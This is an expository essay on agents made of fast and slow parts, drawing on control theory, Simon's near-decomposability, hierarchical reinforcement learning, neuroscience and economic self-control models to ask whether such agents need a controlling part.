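# Agents made of fast and slow parts, and whether they need a controller

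## What it means for one agent to have fast and slow parts

An agent, in the broad sense, is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. People, companies and robots are all agents, and all contain processes that run at very different speeds. Researchers in control theory (the engineering of systems that correct their own errors), neuroscience, economics and philosophy have often modelled such an agent as a coalition of parts that each have their own state, speed or goal and together produce the agent's behaviour. They disagree about what holds the coalition together, especially about whether one part has to be in charge.

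In *Gaze and gait dynamics are shaped by terrain type during urban walking*, Ladouce and Gillebert (2026) had twenty young adults walk a 1.9 km route through a city wearing eye trackers and foot sensors. On flat pavement, they walked at 5.81 km/h and took about 113 steps a minute. At that pace, each step on the way to a shop at the far end of the route would take about half a second, and the whole walk would take about twenty minutes.

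A walker responds to a disturbance at several speeds within a single step. Shinya, Kawashima and Nakazawa (2016), in *Temporal, but not Directional, Prior Knowledge Shortens Muscle Reflex Latency*, had eleven men walk on a treadmill and suddenly sped up the belt under the right foot just after it landed. The soleus, a deep calf muscle, responded after 44 milliseconds. The gastrocnemius, the larger calf muscle above it, took 72 milliseconds, or 58 if warning tones over the three preceding strides had let the walker predict when the jolt would come. A broader response across the legs and trunk comes at around 100 milliseconds, and Chvatal and Ting (2013), in *Common muscle synergies for balance and walking*, describe it as serving the balance of the whole body and not merely the posture of one limb. Changing where the foot lands takes longer still, more than 150 milliseconds after a sideways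 push, according to *Foot Placement Modulation Diminishes for Perturbations Near Foot Contact*.

Steering is slower. In *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering* (Tuhkanen, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2019), people steering along a winding path tracked with their eyes points that they would reach one to three seconds later. The errand lasts minutes, and the decision to cook tonight that led to it may be hours old.

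An expectation that took a few seconds to build up made the gastrocnemius, a calf muscle, respond 14 milliseconds sooner, but did not change the timing of the response in the soleus, another calf muscle. This suggests that the levels might connect through slow processes that adjust particular fast ones in advance without triggering them.

### Three senses of "timescale"

To call the reflex fast and the errand slow is to run together three quantities.

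*Update rate* is how often a part revises its output, in updates per second. In a robot, a programmer chooses it. Update rates are harder to define in brains, which have no common clock. *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (Jaeger, 2020) lists "unclocked parallelism" among the features of brains that engineers hope to copy. Experimenters therefore often measure delays instead, because a delay limits the update rate. For example, a muscle response that takes 44 milliseconds to begin cannot correct its own last correction more than about twenty times a second.

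A part's *time constant* measures how long its state persists. If the state decays exponentially from $x(0)$, its value after time $t$ is $x(t) = x(0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$, and the time constant $\tau$ is the time at which about 37% of $x(0)$ remains.

A part's *time horizon* is how far into the future it gives weight to rewards. Economists and computer scientists usually express it through a discount factor $\gamma$, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. A reward $n$ steps away therefore counts for $\gamma^n$ of its full value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight falls to 37% after about a hundred steps, which is ten seconds if a step lasts a tenth of a second and more than three months if a step is a day. Because the horizon in seconds depends on both the discount factor and the step length, an engineer who doubles a module's update rate without changing its discount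 factor halves its horizon, perhaps unintentionally.

Update rate, time constant and horizon can vary independently. A running average that takes in a new reading a hundred times a second and gives each one a weight of a thousandth has a high update rate, but its time constant is about ten seconds, and it has no horizon because it does not weigh rewards. Someone who shops once a week and buys whatever looks good at that moment has a very low update rate and a horizon of perhaps an hour. A chess program may revise its choice of move many times a second with a horizon that extends to the end of the game. *Retinal motion statistics during natural locomotion* reports that people on foot alternate between looking near and far, presumably to find footholds and to plan a path. Their eyes move at much the same speed for both the short horizon and the long one.

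The distinction matters when evidence about one property is used to support a claim about another. Long-lasting activity in a patch of brain tissue does not show that the tissue looks far ahead, and a part that looks far ahead need not update slowly.

### When a division into parts is real

A walker's "fast part" is only a convenient grouping unless it reflects something about how the walker's processes affect one another.

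In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), Ando and Simon, who had economic models in mind, gave a condition under which a system's short-run and long-run behaviour can be described separately. A system is nearly decomposable if its variables fall into groups, with all the strong effects between variables in the same group and only effects close to zero between groups. Ando and Simon showed that the behaviour of such a system combines the behaviour of two simpler systems. One is a set of independent groups, which describes the short run, and the other has a single variable for each group and describes the long run.

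In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explained the result with the example of a building. Its outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between its rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The temperatures start out uneven. After several hours, the cubicles in each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ from each other. After several days, the whole building is close to one temperature. An observer needs only one thermometer per room after the first few hours.

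Some invented numbers make the mechanism plain. Let there be two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. For every degree of difference, a cubicle's temperature moves by 1 degree an hour towards its neighbour in the same room, and by 0.01 degrees an hour towards each cubicle in the other room. For the first cubicle of room A this gives

$$\frac{dA_1}{dt} = (A_2 - A_1) + 0.01\,(B_1 - A_1) + 0.01\,(B_2 - A_1).$$

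Subtracting the matching equation for $A_2$ shows that the difference within the room shrinks at a rate of 2.02 per hour, a time constant of about half an hour. Averaging the two equations, and doing the same for room B, shows that the gap between the room averages shrinks at 0.04 per hour, a time constant of 25 hours. If room A's cubicles start at 30 and 10 degrees and room B's at 16 and 8, then after three hours the cubicles within each room differ by less than a twentieth of a degree, while the rooms are still about 7 degrees apart. The equation for that gap contains only the averages, so room A affects room B the same way whether its average of 20 came from 30 and 10 or from 21 and 19.

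Simon's statement of the general result is that each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. This gives a principled reason to speak of parts. It also gives a reason to expect fast and slow behaviour to appear together, since strong links within groups produce fast behaviour and weak links between groups produce slow behaviour.

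No part of the building controls the rest, however. Its slow variables are averages, and no room sets targets for another. Simon used "hierarchy" for any system of nested subsystems, and "formal hierarchy" for the special case, as in offices and armies, where each subsystem has a boss. Heat flow also involves no planning, so the theorem covers time constants but not planning horizons. Simon did mention a general belief that executives plan further ahead the higher they sit in an organisation, but that remark is about firms and isn't part of the mathematics.

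Simon granted that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he expected such systems to be common in nature. He argued for this with an example of two watchmakers. Each builds watches of a thousand pieces and has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted each time he adds a piece. One builds in stable units of ten. The other has to start from scratch after every interruption and, on Simon's estimate, needs about four thousand times as long per watch, though Simon did not mean the figure literally. By the same argument, evolution would reach complex forms much sooner by way of stable sub-units. The argument is more useful for explaining why organisms have organs than for locating the boundaries inside a brain.

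Some parts of a system do not fit into any single group. Simon's example is consumption, which has strong links to most other sectors of an economy. *Complex systems* (2011) adds labour unions and business lobbies, which act both inside and outside the political system. *The architecture of complexity*, a commentary on Simon's essay of the same title, says that Simon hoped such cross-cutting links would matter less.

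The walker's fast and slow processes can also share machinery. Chvatal and Ting recorded sixteen muscles in seven people while jolting them in twelve directions as they stood and walked. They found that most of the muscle synergies (fixed patterns in which several muscles contract together) used to recover balance were also used in ordinary walking. Recovering balance is a brief reaction, while walking is a rhythm that may go on for an hour, so sorting a walker's processes by speed can give different parts from sorting them by machinery.

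### Coherence, and three ways to lack it

Whether a coalition needs a controller depends on what we want from the coalition. Writers usually call this coherence, but they use the word to mean at least three things.

Saying that fast and slow parts make up one agent can mean that their actions do not undo each other, which is coherence in action. A heater that switches on below 22 degrees and an air conditioner that switches on above 18 lack this coherence, because they will work against each other all day if the room sits at 20.

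It can also mean that the agent keeps judging the same plan best, and so does not reverse it, unless it learns something new. Economists call this time consistency. A walker who decides at home to walk past the bakery, knowing exactly what is in the window, but buys a cake when she gets there is not time-consistent. If she wants the cake only when it is close, she is showing present bias.

The third meaning, from decision theory (the mathematical study of choice), is that nobody can lead the agent through a series of trades to a sure loss. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay ten pence to swap a fruit for one he prefers. Starting with a plum, he swaps it for a pear, the pear for an apple, and the apple for a plum. He then has a plum again, but has lost thirty pence.

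An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. The woman at the bakery has excellent balance, and the muscles that carry her through the door work together. The man with the fruit may have had the same circular preferences for forty years. A finding about reflexes therefore settles little about plans, and a theorem about trades need not apply to muscles.

### Controllers and dictators

A part of an agent can be "in charge" in two senses. It is a controller if it sets the targets of the other parts and none of them sets its targets. It is a dictator, in the theory of combining preferences, if its preferences alone fix the preferences of the whole. The controller and the dictator can be different parts. On a hospital ward where the staff care only about carrying out one patient's wishes, the patient is the dictator, even when he is asleep. The nurse who hands out the tasks is the controller,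 though she may have no view about what he should want.

Control can also pass between parts without any part assigning it. Two people who share a kitchen can take turns choosing dinner by following a rota that doesn't depend on what either likes to eat. A queue, a coin toss or a rule that the largest signal wins could also decide which part has control. Another neutral procedure is to add the signals together. The body may combine balance and walking this way, so that neither has to override the other. Chvatal and Ting report that corrective muscle responses appear to be added to the walking pattern, so the muscles receive something like the sum of the two.

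Observation alone seldom shows whether an agent has a controlling part. Ladouce and Gillebert's walkers looked at the ground 13% of the time on flat pavement and 39% of the time on dirt paths. A controlling part may have assessed the terrain and shifted their gaze from far to near, or a simple rule may have lowered it after an unsteady step.

### Four views of what holds the agent together

Most positions in the literature are versions of four views. The first is that slow parts govern fast ones: the errand determines the route, the route determines the next few steps, and reflexes keep each step steady. The second is that the parts bargain, so the walker's choice at the bakery is a settlement between an interest in cake now and an interest in health later. The third is that control is spread across the whole system: events at every speed affect events at every other, and no part or bargain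 accounts for the result. The fourth is that there is a single agent with no separate parties inside it, which keeps some memories longer than others and weighs both near and distant rewards.

Some of their disagreements can be tested. Recordings can show whether a brain has boundaries of the kind that Ando and Simon described, or whether fast and slow activity run through the same tissue. Damage to a supposed controller should wreck coordination if slow parts govern, but do much less harm if control is spread out. Choice experiments can help show whether the parts are subagents, meaning parts that can usefully be described as having their own goals. That description is useful only if it predicts choices that a single set of preferences would not. Whether a coalition can avoid sure loss without a dictator is a question for mathematical proof, and the answer depends heavily on the assumptions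 made about the parts.

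## The view that slow parts govern fast ones

Control engineers have the best evidence that slow parts can govern fast ones, because they build such systems and can prove when they will work. In the usual design, one controller measures a slowly changing quantity and uses it to set a target for a second quantity. A faster controller then drives the second quantity to that target. Engineers call this cascade control, and they call the slow controller the outer loop and the fast one the inner loop. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, counts it among the standard tools of industry.

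Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, apply this view to an aircraft that takes off vertically. The outer loop compares the aircraft's sideways position with the desired one and sets a roll angle. The inner loop directs the thrust so that the aircraft rolls to that angle. They design the inner loop to follow commands that vary at up to about 10 radians a second, ten times the figure for the outer loop. While designing the outer loop, they treat the inner one as perfect and replace its dynamics with a constant. Because this simplification could fail, they check the finished design with the real inner loop restored. The phase margin (roughly, how much extra lag the system can take before it becomes unstable) is 68 degrees, above the 45 they required. They remark that going straight from position to thrust would have been very challenging.

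Cascade control also lets the inner loop correct a disturbance before it spreads. *Designing Cascade Control System with PI Controllers*, a worked example from the software company MathWorks, compares a cascade with a single controller on the same process. The two follow a change of target almost equally well, but the cascade is much better at rejecting a disturbance that enters the inner loop.

### Why the inner loop has to be faster

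Suppose that a walker has drifted a distance $x$ to one side of the line she means to follow, and let $y$ be her sideways speed. The slow part sets a target speed of $-kx$, so that the further she is from the line, the faster she should move back. The fast part brings her actual speed to the target with time constant $\varepsilon$. Writing a dash for a rate of change,

$$x' = y, \qquad \varepsilon y' = -y - kx.$$

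If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, her speed is practically always on target. Then $y = -kx$, the pair of equations collapses to $x' = -kx$, and she drifts back to the line with time constant $1/k$. For larger values, substituting one equation into the other gives $\varepsilon x'' + x' + kx = 0$. Its solutions are built from terms $e^{st}$ with

$$s = \frac{-1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4\varepsilon k}}{2\varepsilon}.$$

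If $k = 1$ per second and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ seconds, the two values of $s$ are about $-8.87$ and $-1.13$, giving time constants of 0.11 and 0.89 seconds. These are close to the 0.1 and 1 seconds that the fast and slow parts would have alone. A walker who starts a metre off the line with no sideways speed comes back smoothly and never crosses it.

When $\varepsilon = 1$, the number under the square root is negative, so the solution oscillates. The walker crosses the line after about 2.4 seconds, and at 3.6 seconds she is 16 cm off on the other side. Neither part is faulty; she overshoots because her target speed has changed by the time her actual speed gets near it. Oscillation begins when $4\varepsilon k$ exceeds 1, that is, when the fast part's time constant is more than a quarter of $1/k$.

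Kokotovic (1983), in *Applications Of Singular Perturbation Techniques to Control Problems*, sets out the general result, known to mathematicians as Tikhonov's theorem. If the fast variables reliably settle when the slow ones are held fixed, then for small enough $\varepsilon$ the whole system behaves almost exactly like a simpler one in which the fast variables have already settled, except during a brief opening interval. Kokotovic remarks that engineers had been simplifying their models this way long before they learned what the method was called. Bakker (2025), in *Multi-Agent, Multi-Scale Systems with the Koopman Operator*, uses the same simplification for simulated agents with two levels of control. A slow controller sets a target and the fast machinery settles to it, so the program that plans the slow controller's moves can leave out the fast variables.

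The condition about settling is essential. According to *Justification of quasi-stationary approximation in models of gene expression* (2019), the simplification can fail if the fast part's resting state is unstable, however large the gap in speed.

Sources differ on how much faster the inner loop should be. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control*, from an online engineering course, says at least three times and rejects ten as more than necessary. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) recommends at least five times, and MathWorks uses ten. This spread is unsurprising because the safe ratio depends on the process. The walker's two equations can overshoot but can never become unstable, while adding a third lag to the loop can make instability possible. Åström and Murray describe two processes that differ only by two extra lags of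 0.025 time units and respond almost identically without feedback. Under strong feedback, the process with the extra lags becomes unstable while the other remains stable. The feedback shortens the stable process's time constant to about 0.01, which is less than the extra lags, so they are no longer negligible.

A speed gap is not the only remedy, however. *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) presents a method that keeps a cascade stable when both loops run on a single timescale. The inner loop receives a signal that shows how fast its target is moving. For the walker, this adds one term:

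$$\varepsilon y' = -y - kx - \varepsilon k y.$$

The mismatch between her speed and its target, $y + kx$, now dies away at rate $1/\varepsilon$ whatever $x$ is doing. The two values of $s$ become $-k$ and $-1/\varepsilon$, which are always real, so she returns without crossing the line even with $\varepsilon = 1$. The speed gap therefore compensates for missing information, since an inner loop with no signal about where its target is heading can still follow it if the target moves slowly.

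That saving in information explains much of the appeal of hierarchy outside engineering. *Hierarchical Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a delivery robot with three layers. The top layer holds a list of named places to visit and sends the middle layer the coordinates of the next one, with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards those coordinates and turns left whenever the robot's single whisker touches something. The bottom layer turns the wheels. The top layer receives only a signal of whether the robot has arrived, so it has no data on obstacles, and the middle layer has no data on the rest of the list. Lower layers run faster and plan less far ahead. According to the textbook, a single large reasoning program connecting the sensors to the wheels would be too slow to avoid obstacles.

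### Learning to set the targets

The robot's programmer wrote its layers by hand. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, the higher level can learn which instructions to give the lower one. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave the standard account. In it, the higher level chooses among options, each of which is a whole course of action. An option specifies the situations in which it may start, a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation), and the probability of stopping in each situation it reaches. For example, the option "walk to the corner" might start anywhere on the street, pick one step at a time, and stop at the corner or at a locked gate.

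The higher level chooses an option, waits for it to end, and revises its estimate of how good the choice was. Write $Q(s,o)$ for the estimated value of starting option $o$ in situation $s$. If the option lasts $n$ steps, yields rewards $r_1$ to $r_n$ and ends in situation $s'$, the update is

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\Big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\Big],$$

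where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for a single step and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the corner is five steps away, each step gives a reward of −1, the best option from the corner is worth 20, and $\gamma = 0.9$. After discounting, the steps contribute −4.10 and the best option contributes 11.81, for a total of 7.71. If the old estimate was 5 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the new estimate is 6.36. This single update carries the value of the corner back over five steps, whereas a learner that valued one step at a time would usually need several passes along the street. Sutton, Precup and Singh showed the same effect in a small world of four connected rooms, where value estimates spread room by room with options for walking to a doorway, but only square by square with single steps.

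The higher level in this scheme is slow only in its update rate. Its horizon in seconds is the same as before, because it discounts by $\gamma^n$ per choice, about 0.59 here, and its choices are five steps apart.

Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, went further and gave each level its own goals. Managers set tasks for sub-managers, who set tasks for the level below them, down to workers that take single steps through a maze. A manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out a command even if the command was a bad one, and withholds the reward if the sub-manager disobeys, even if it happens to find the prize. Each manager sees the maze only at the scale of its own tasks. The lower levels can therefore learn to carry out commands while the upper levels are still learning which commands to give. The hierarchy explored the maze more efficiently than an ordinary single-level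 learner and built a fuller map.

This is government in the strict sense, with a controlling part at the top and subagents below it whose goals come from above.

### Slow levels in the brain

Kiebel, Daunizeau and Friston (2008) proposed something similar for the cortex in *A Hierarchy of Time-Scales and the Brain*. They began from the world that a brain has to perceive. The sounds in a bird's song change within a fraction of a second, but which sounds are likely depends on where the bird is in its song, and that changes more slowly. They captured this with a fast state $x_1$ whose rule of motion contains a parameter $v$, and a slow state $x_2$ that determines the parameter:

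$$x_1' = f(x_1, v), \qquad v = g(x_2).$$

While the bird produces one chirp, $x_2$ hardly moves, so $v$ is practically constant and the fast state follows a fixed rule. As $x_2$ drifts, the rule changes, and the bird produces a different sort of chirp. A brain with the same structure could use its slow states to keep track of whole sequences of fast ones. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and an error signal travels back up to correct the prediction.

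Kiebel, Daunizeau and Friston supported the proposal with simulations and a review of earlier experiments. They argued that cortical areas deal with slower changes the further they are from the areas that receive sensory input, and that this is clearest in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The simulations show that such a hierarchy can work, but not that the cortex is organized as one.

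The model also uses the word "govern" loosely. A roll angle is a target for the inner loop to reach, whereas the parameter $v$ is more like a set of rules that doesn't fix exactly what the fast level does. The slow states also depend on the senses, since error signals from below change them. The equations don't determine whether the slow level therefore controls the fast one or is merely well informed.

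### Planners and doers

Economists usually put one part in charge because of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, as when a walker is tempted by cake only once she reaches the bakery. In several of their models, a far-sighted part restrains a short-sighted one. These models differ most in what they assume each part knows.

Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, describe a person as one planner and a series of doers, with a new doer for each period. Each doer cares only about consumption in its own period and would spend everything it could. The planner consumes nothing itself, and its satisfaction depends on how all the doers fare over a lifetime. It can change the doers' incentives, for example by making extravagance feel shameful, or limit their choices with a rule, such as a pension scheme that locks money away. Thaler and Shefrin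 compare this relationship to that between a firm's owners and its managers. The planner can predict the doers, which have no need to predict anything themselves.

The conflict is narrower in Fudenberg and Levine's *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006). The long-run and short-run selves enjoy exactly the same things in any one period, but the short-run self ignores all later periods. In each period, the long-run self moves first and can change, at a cost, what the short-run self wants. The short-run self then chooses. Because the long-run self can foresee that choice perfectly, the two-player game reduces to one person maximising long-run welfare minus a cost of self-control, which grows with the immediate pleasure that the short-run self gives up.

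In an invented example, eating a cake brings 10 units of pleasure today and 12 units of harm later, a net loss of 2. If self-control lowers utility by 0.1 for each unit of pleasure forgone, refusing the cake loses only 1 unit, so the long-run self refuses. If the rate rises to 0.3 on a tiring day, refusing loses 3 units, so the long-run self lets the short-run self eat. A lapse in this model is a decision by the long-run self, so the fact that people give in to temptation does not by itself refute the model.

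Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, dropped the assumption that the ruler is well informed. Their far-sighted system makes the rules, but only the short-sighted system knows how much consumption is worth today. A fixed ration would ignore that knowledge, and asking would not help because the short-sighted system would claim every day that consumption is worth a lot. Brocas and Carrillo show that the best rule lets the person consume more today only by working more today. Since the short-sighted system dislikes today's work, it accepts only when consumption is worth a lot. They also show that a person under such rules becomes less impatient as the delay grows, although neither system has that pattern built into its preferences.

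### From "slow" to "in charge"

In all these models the slow part governs the fast one, but "slow" refers to different properties. The chooser of options has a low update rate. The higher level in Kiebel, Daunizeau and Friston's model has a long time constant. The economists' planner has a long horizon, though in Fudenberg and Levine's model both selves act once per period and so update at the same rate.

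Each model also contains a separate assumption that puts the slow part in charge. The managers hand out the rewards, the long-run self moves first, and someone has wired the outer loop's output into the inner loop's target. Kokotovic gives a pair of systems that shows how much depends on the wiring. Let $u$ be a command from outside. In system A,

$$\varepsilon z' = -z + u, \qquad x' = -x + z,$$

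and in system B,

$$x' = -x + u, \qquad \varepsilon z' = -z + x.$$

Systems A and B each have a part $x$ with time constant 1 and a part $z$ with the much shorter time constant $\varepsilon$. The command goes to the fast part in A and to the slow part in B, and the other part follows. Measuring only the time constants would not distinguish the two systems. A moving ship is like A because the rudder, which turns in seconds, steers the hull, which takes minutes to come round. Simon's rooms fit neither pattern, because their average temperatures changed slowly without setting a target for anything.

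The slow variables barely move while the fast ones settle, so they are effectively constant for the fast part. This is true even in system A, where the slow variable has no effect on the fast part.

The gap in speed also doesn't guarantee that the slow part determines its own future. In another of Kokotovic's examples, the fast variable has two stable resting points and an unstable one between them, at 2. If the fast variable starts below 2, it drops to the lower resting point, and the slow variable then decays towards zero. If it starts above 2, it goes to 4, and the slow variable grows without limit before three units of time have passed. Tikhonov's theorem applies to both cases up to that point. The slow variable starts at the same value in both cases, so its path depends on where the fast variable starts, even though the initial difference in the fast variable's movement is over almost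 at once.

Kinsler (2024), in *A multi-agent model of hierarchical decision dynamics*, sets speed and authority separately. His simulated agents form a tree in which each parent has two children, and the children take three steps for every one the parent takes. Every agent observes the world, forms a judgement and acts. Its action gives 20% weight to its own judgement and 80% to its parent's. If those weights are changed to 100% and 0%, every agent acts on its own judgement, although the top of the tree is still just as slow. An agent's judgement also draws on its parent and its children, at 10% each, so even with the original weights the agent at the top adjusts its view to those below.

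Someone trying to steer a two-speed system from outside might do better to start with the fast part. *Controllability of multiplex, multi-timescale networks* (2016) examines networks of two linked layers that receive outside signals through only one layer. When that layer is the faster one, widening the speed gap makes the whole network easier to control, up to a critical ratio. Beyond that ratio, the fast layer alone determines how many inputs full control requires.

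Feedback is one reason observation alone rarely reveals a controller. Åström and Murray open their book by warning that simple causal reasoning about feedback is difficult, because each part influences the other and the argument becomes circular. In the walker's equations, for example, her position sets the target for her speed, and her speed changes her position. To call position the governor, we have to know that $-kx$ is a target. An engineer can read this off the design, but a physiologist has to establish it by intervening in the system.

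### The defenders' reply

A defender of the hierarchical view can accept all of this, and should defend only the claim that a part must be slower than the parts it governs. Slow parts that govern nothing are consistent with that claim, and there is a good argument for it. Suppose a target swings back and forth and a follower moves towards it with time constant $\tau$, as the walker's speed did. If one full swing takes ten times $\tau$, the follower's swings are 85% as large as the target's. If a full swing takes only $\tau$, they are 16% as large. So if a governing part changed the target that quickly, the follower would do little more than stay near the target's average.

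The argument is sound, but it requires only that the target change slowly. The part that sets the target can be fast. A helmsman can look at the compass every second and hold one heading for an hour. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved a version of this for options. If a learner has accurate values, it never does worse, and often does better, by checking at every step whether another option has become more valuable and switching if so. Such a chooser updates as often as the policy beneath it and still controls it. Engineers also analyse nested controllers whose outer loop is faster than the rest of the system, as in *Stability of DC Microgrids with Nested Nonlinear Control Frameworks* (2025), which concerns small direct-current power networks. *Sensitivity-conditioning* relaxes even the requirement that the target change slowly, as long as the follower receives a signal about where the target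 is going.

Defenders can also appeal to mathematical results about networks that nobody designed. In *Maximal switchability of centralized networks*, Vakulenko, Morozov and Radulescu (2018) model networks of genes or neurons in which a few nodes respond slowly and the rest respond fast. They prove that, under general conditions and with almost any pattern of connections, the network's long-run behaviour depends only on the states of the slow nodes. When the slow nodes are also hubs, each with many fast satellites, changing one hub's response time can take the network from a single resting state to many possible patterns of activity, some of them chaotic. This gives the slow nodes about as much influence as they could have, but the fast connections still supply the rule by which the slow nodes change. So although the slow nodes' states are enough to predict the network's long-run behaviour,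 the theorem doesn't settle which variables set targets.

The objection that slow parts take correction from below is easier to answer. NTNU, a Norwegian technical university, teaches a hierarchy for chemical plants in which an economic layer passes set points to a supervisory layer, which sits above a regulatory layer that keeps the plant stable. The supervisory layer also has to keep the regulatory layer's valves and pumps from reaching their limits, and it switches to controlling a different variable when a constraint comes into force. Events at the bottom therefore alter the targets that come from above. But a fully open valve gives the supervisory layer information, not a target, and a controlling part that responds to information is still in control. The same answer applies to the error signals in Kiebel, Daunizeau and Friston's model of the cortex.

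This view works less well when the lower part has its own interests and knows something the upper part needs to know. A valve cannot gain by misreporting its position, but Brocas and Carrillo's short-sighted system can gain by exaggerating the value of today's cake. The far-sighted system can get the truth only by offering terms that the short-sighted one will accept when the cake is worth it and refuse when it is not. The far-sighted system still governs in the sense that it sets the terms. If the short-sighted system could make a counter-offer or hold out for better terms, the two would be bargaining.

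## The view that the parts bargain with one another

Self-control may not need a far-sighted part in charge. George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, argued in *Picoeconomics* (1992), and more simply in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), that a person contains many competing interests, some in pleasures available soon and others in later benefits, and that what people call the will is a settlement among them. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso describe the relationship among these interests as "limited warfare".

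The account starts from a fact about impatience. In Ainslie's early work, according to *It will be worth it, in the end*, animals tended to prefer the larger of two rewards when both were some way off, and the smaller one when the choice was more immediate. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, describes this pattern with a hyperbolic curve:

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{amount}}{1 + k \times \text{delay}},$$

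where $k$ measures impatience. If $k$ is 1 per day, a reward keeps half its value after one day, a third after two days and an eleventh after ten. Waiting from the tenth day to the eleventh costs very little, because the value only drops from an eleventh to a twelfth. Under exponential discounting, by contrast, each day removes the same fraction. (A mixture of many exponential curves can also produce a hyperbola.)

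Suppose that the walker at the bakery discounts at $k = 1$ per day. A cake is worth 50 units to her when she eats it, and going without is worth 100 units, which she will enjoy a day and a half after she reaches the bakery. At the door, the cake is worth 50 and going without is worth $100/2.5 = 40$, so she buys it. A day earlier, the cake was worth 25 and going without about 29, so she planned to walk past. Her preference switches to the cake twelve hours before she arrives because of her present bias.

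### One cake or a series of cakes

Now suppose that she passes the bakery every five days, and that whatever she does today she will also do on the next three visits. Standing at the door, she compares

$$50 + \frac{50}{6} + \frac{50}{11} + \frac{50}{16} \approx 66.0 \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{100}{2.5} + \frac{100}{7.5} + \frac{100}{12.5} + \frac{100}{17.5} \approx 67.0,$$

and she walks past. With only three visits in the series, the cakes still win.

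| Visits in the series | Cake every time | No cake every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| 4 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| 10 | 75.6 | 85.3 |

The cake looks better only on the first visit, by 10 units. Every later visit is far enough away that the larger reward looks better, by 5.0 units on the second visit, 3.5 on the third and 2.6 on the fourth. Those three leads add up to 11.1 units, which is more than the cake's lead on the first visit.

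Under exponential discounting, lengthening the series of choices cannot change which option is worth more. With a discount factor $\gamma$ per day, the four cakes are worth $50(1 + \gamma^5 + \gamma^{10} + \gamma^{15})$, and going without is worth $100\gamma^{1.5}$ times the same bracket. A longer series multiplies both values by the same factor. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, a study of cigarette smokers, therefore treats the benefit of bundling choices as something that hyperbolic discounting predicts but exponential discounting does not.

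### Precedent in place of a ruler

Four visits count as one choice only if something links them. In Thaler and Shefrin's model, the planner could link them by imposing a rule. On Ainslie's account, the walker's expectations about herself are enough. She cannot be sure what she will do next week, and today's choice is some of the best evidence she has. If she buys the cake, she has reason to expect to buy one next time too, so she loses the prospect of the later benefits as well as today's.

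This restrains the walker without a ruling part that looks further ahead than the others. All the values in the table are those at the bakery door, with the cake within reach and $k$ still at 1. The impatient walker herself therefore prefers the series without cake, as long as she believes that the series is at stake.

Let $p$ be the amount by which she believes abstaining today raises her chance of abstaining on each later visit. With three later visits, she gives up 10 units now and gains about $11.0p$ by abstaining, so $p$ has to exceed 0.91. With nine later visits, the gain is about $19.7p$, and a $p$ of 0.51 is enough. A long series of visits can therefore give her enough reason to abstain even if she regards today's choice as a fairly weak precedent.

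At the door, however, the best outcome for her is to eat the cake today and still go without on the next three visits. The total would be about 77, compared with 67 for abstaining every time. So she has a motive to find a reason why today is special, such as her birthday or the rain. If she believes the reason, the exception does no damage. If she doesn't, or if next week she sees that any day could have been special, the total is back to 66. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating today but may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. In his version, the players are the same person on successive occasions.

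The comparison explains why a single lapse can do so much harm. A recovering alcoholic who tries one drink may lose control completely. Ainslie cites a 1977 experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Believing that they had drunk alcohol produced craving. The alcohol itself did not, though clinicians have sometimes blamed it for stimulating the appetite. He also argues that the process is unstable, because a drinker who notices herself putting off an unrelated chore may take it as a sign of weak will, expect less of herself, and so have less reason to stay sober.

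Direct evidence for the mechanism is thin. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found four experiments on bundling, three of them with positive results. In two of the experiments, some participants chose freely between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one on several occasions. Others were also free to choose each time, but were first told that a person's first choice usually predicts the later ones. A third group had to make one choice that applied to the whole series. Being told about the pattern made people more patient, and having to make a single choice increased their patience further.

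The group under compulsion tests the arithmetic in the table, and only the group that heard the hint tests the effect of precedent. Some members of that second group may have taken the hint as advice about the sensible answer. Ainslie himself calls these experiments suggestive and says that brain imaging has not yet identified any activity that corresponds to the bargaining.

### Why selection might favour a mind in conflict

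Natural selection can produce conflict among the parts of a mind, even though those parts live or die together. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analysed decision-making structures mathematically, assuming that the system has a single purpose and works under natural physiological limits. They found that the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. This answers an evolutionary objection to accounts on which the mind has competing interests, which is that selection acting on the whole person should have removed such conflicts.

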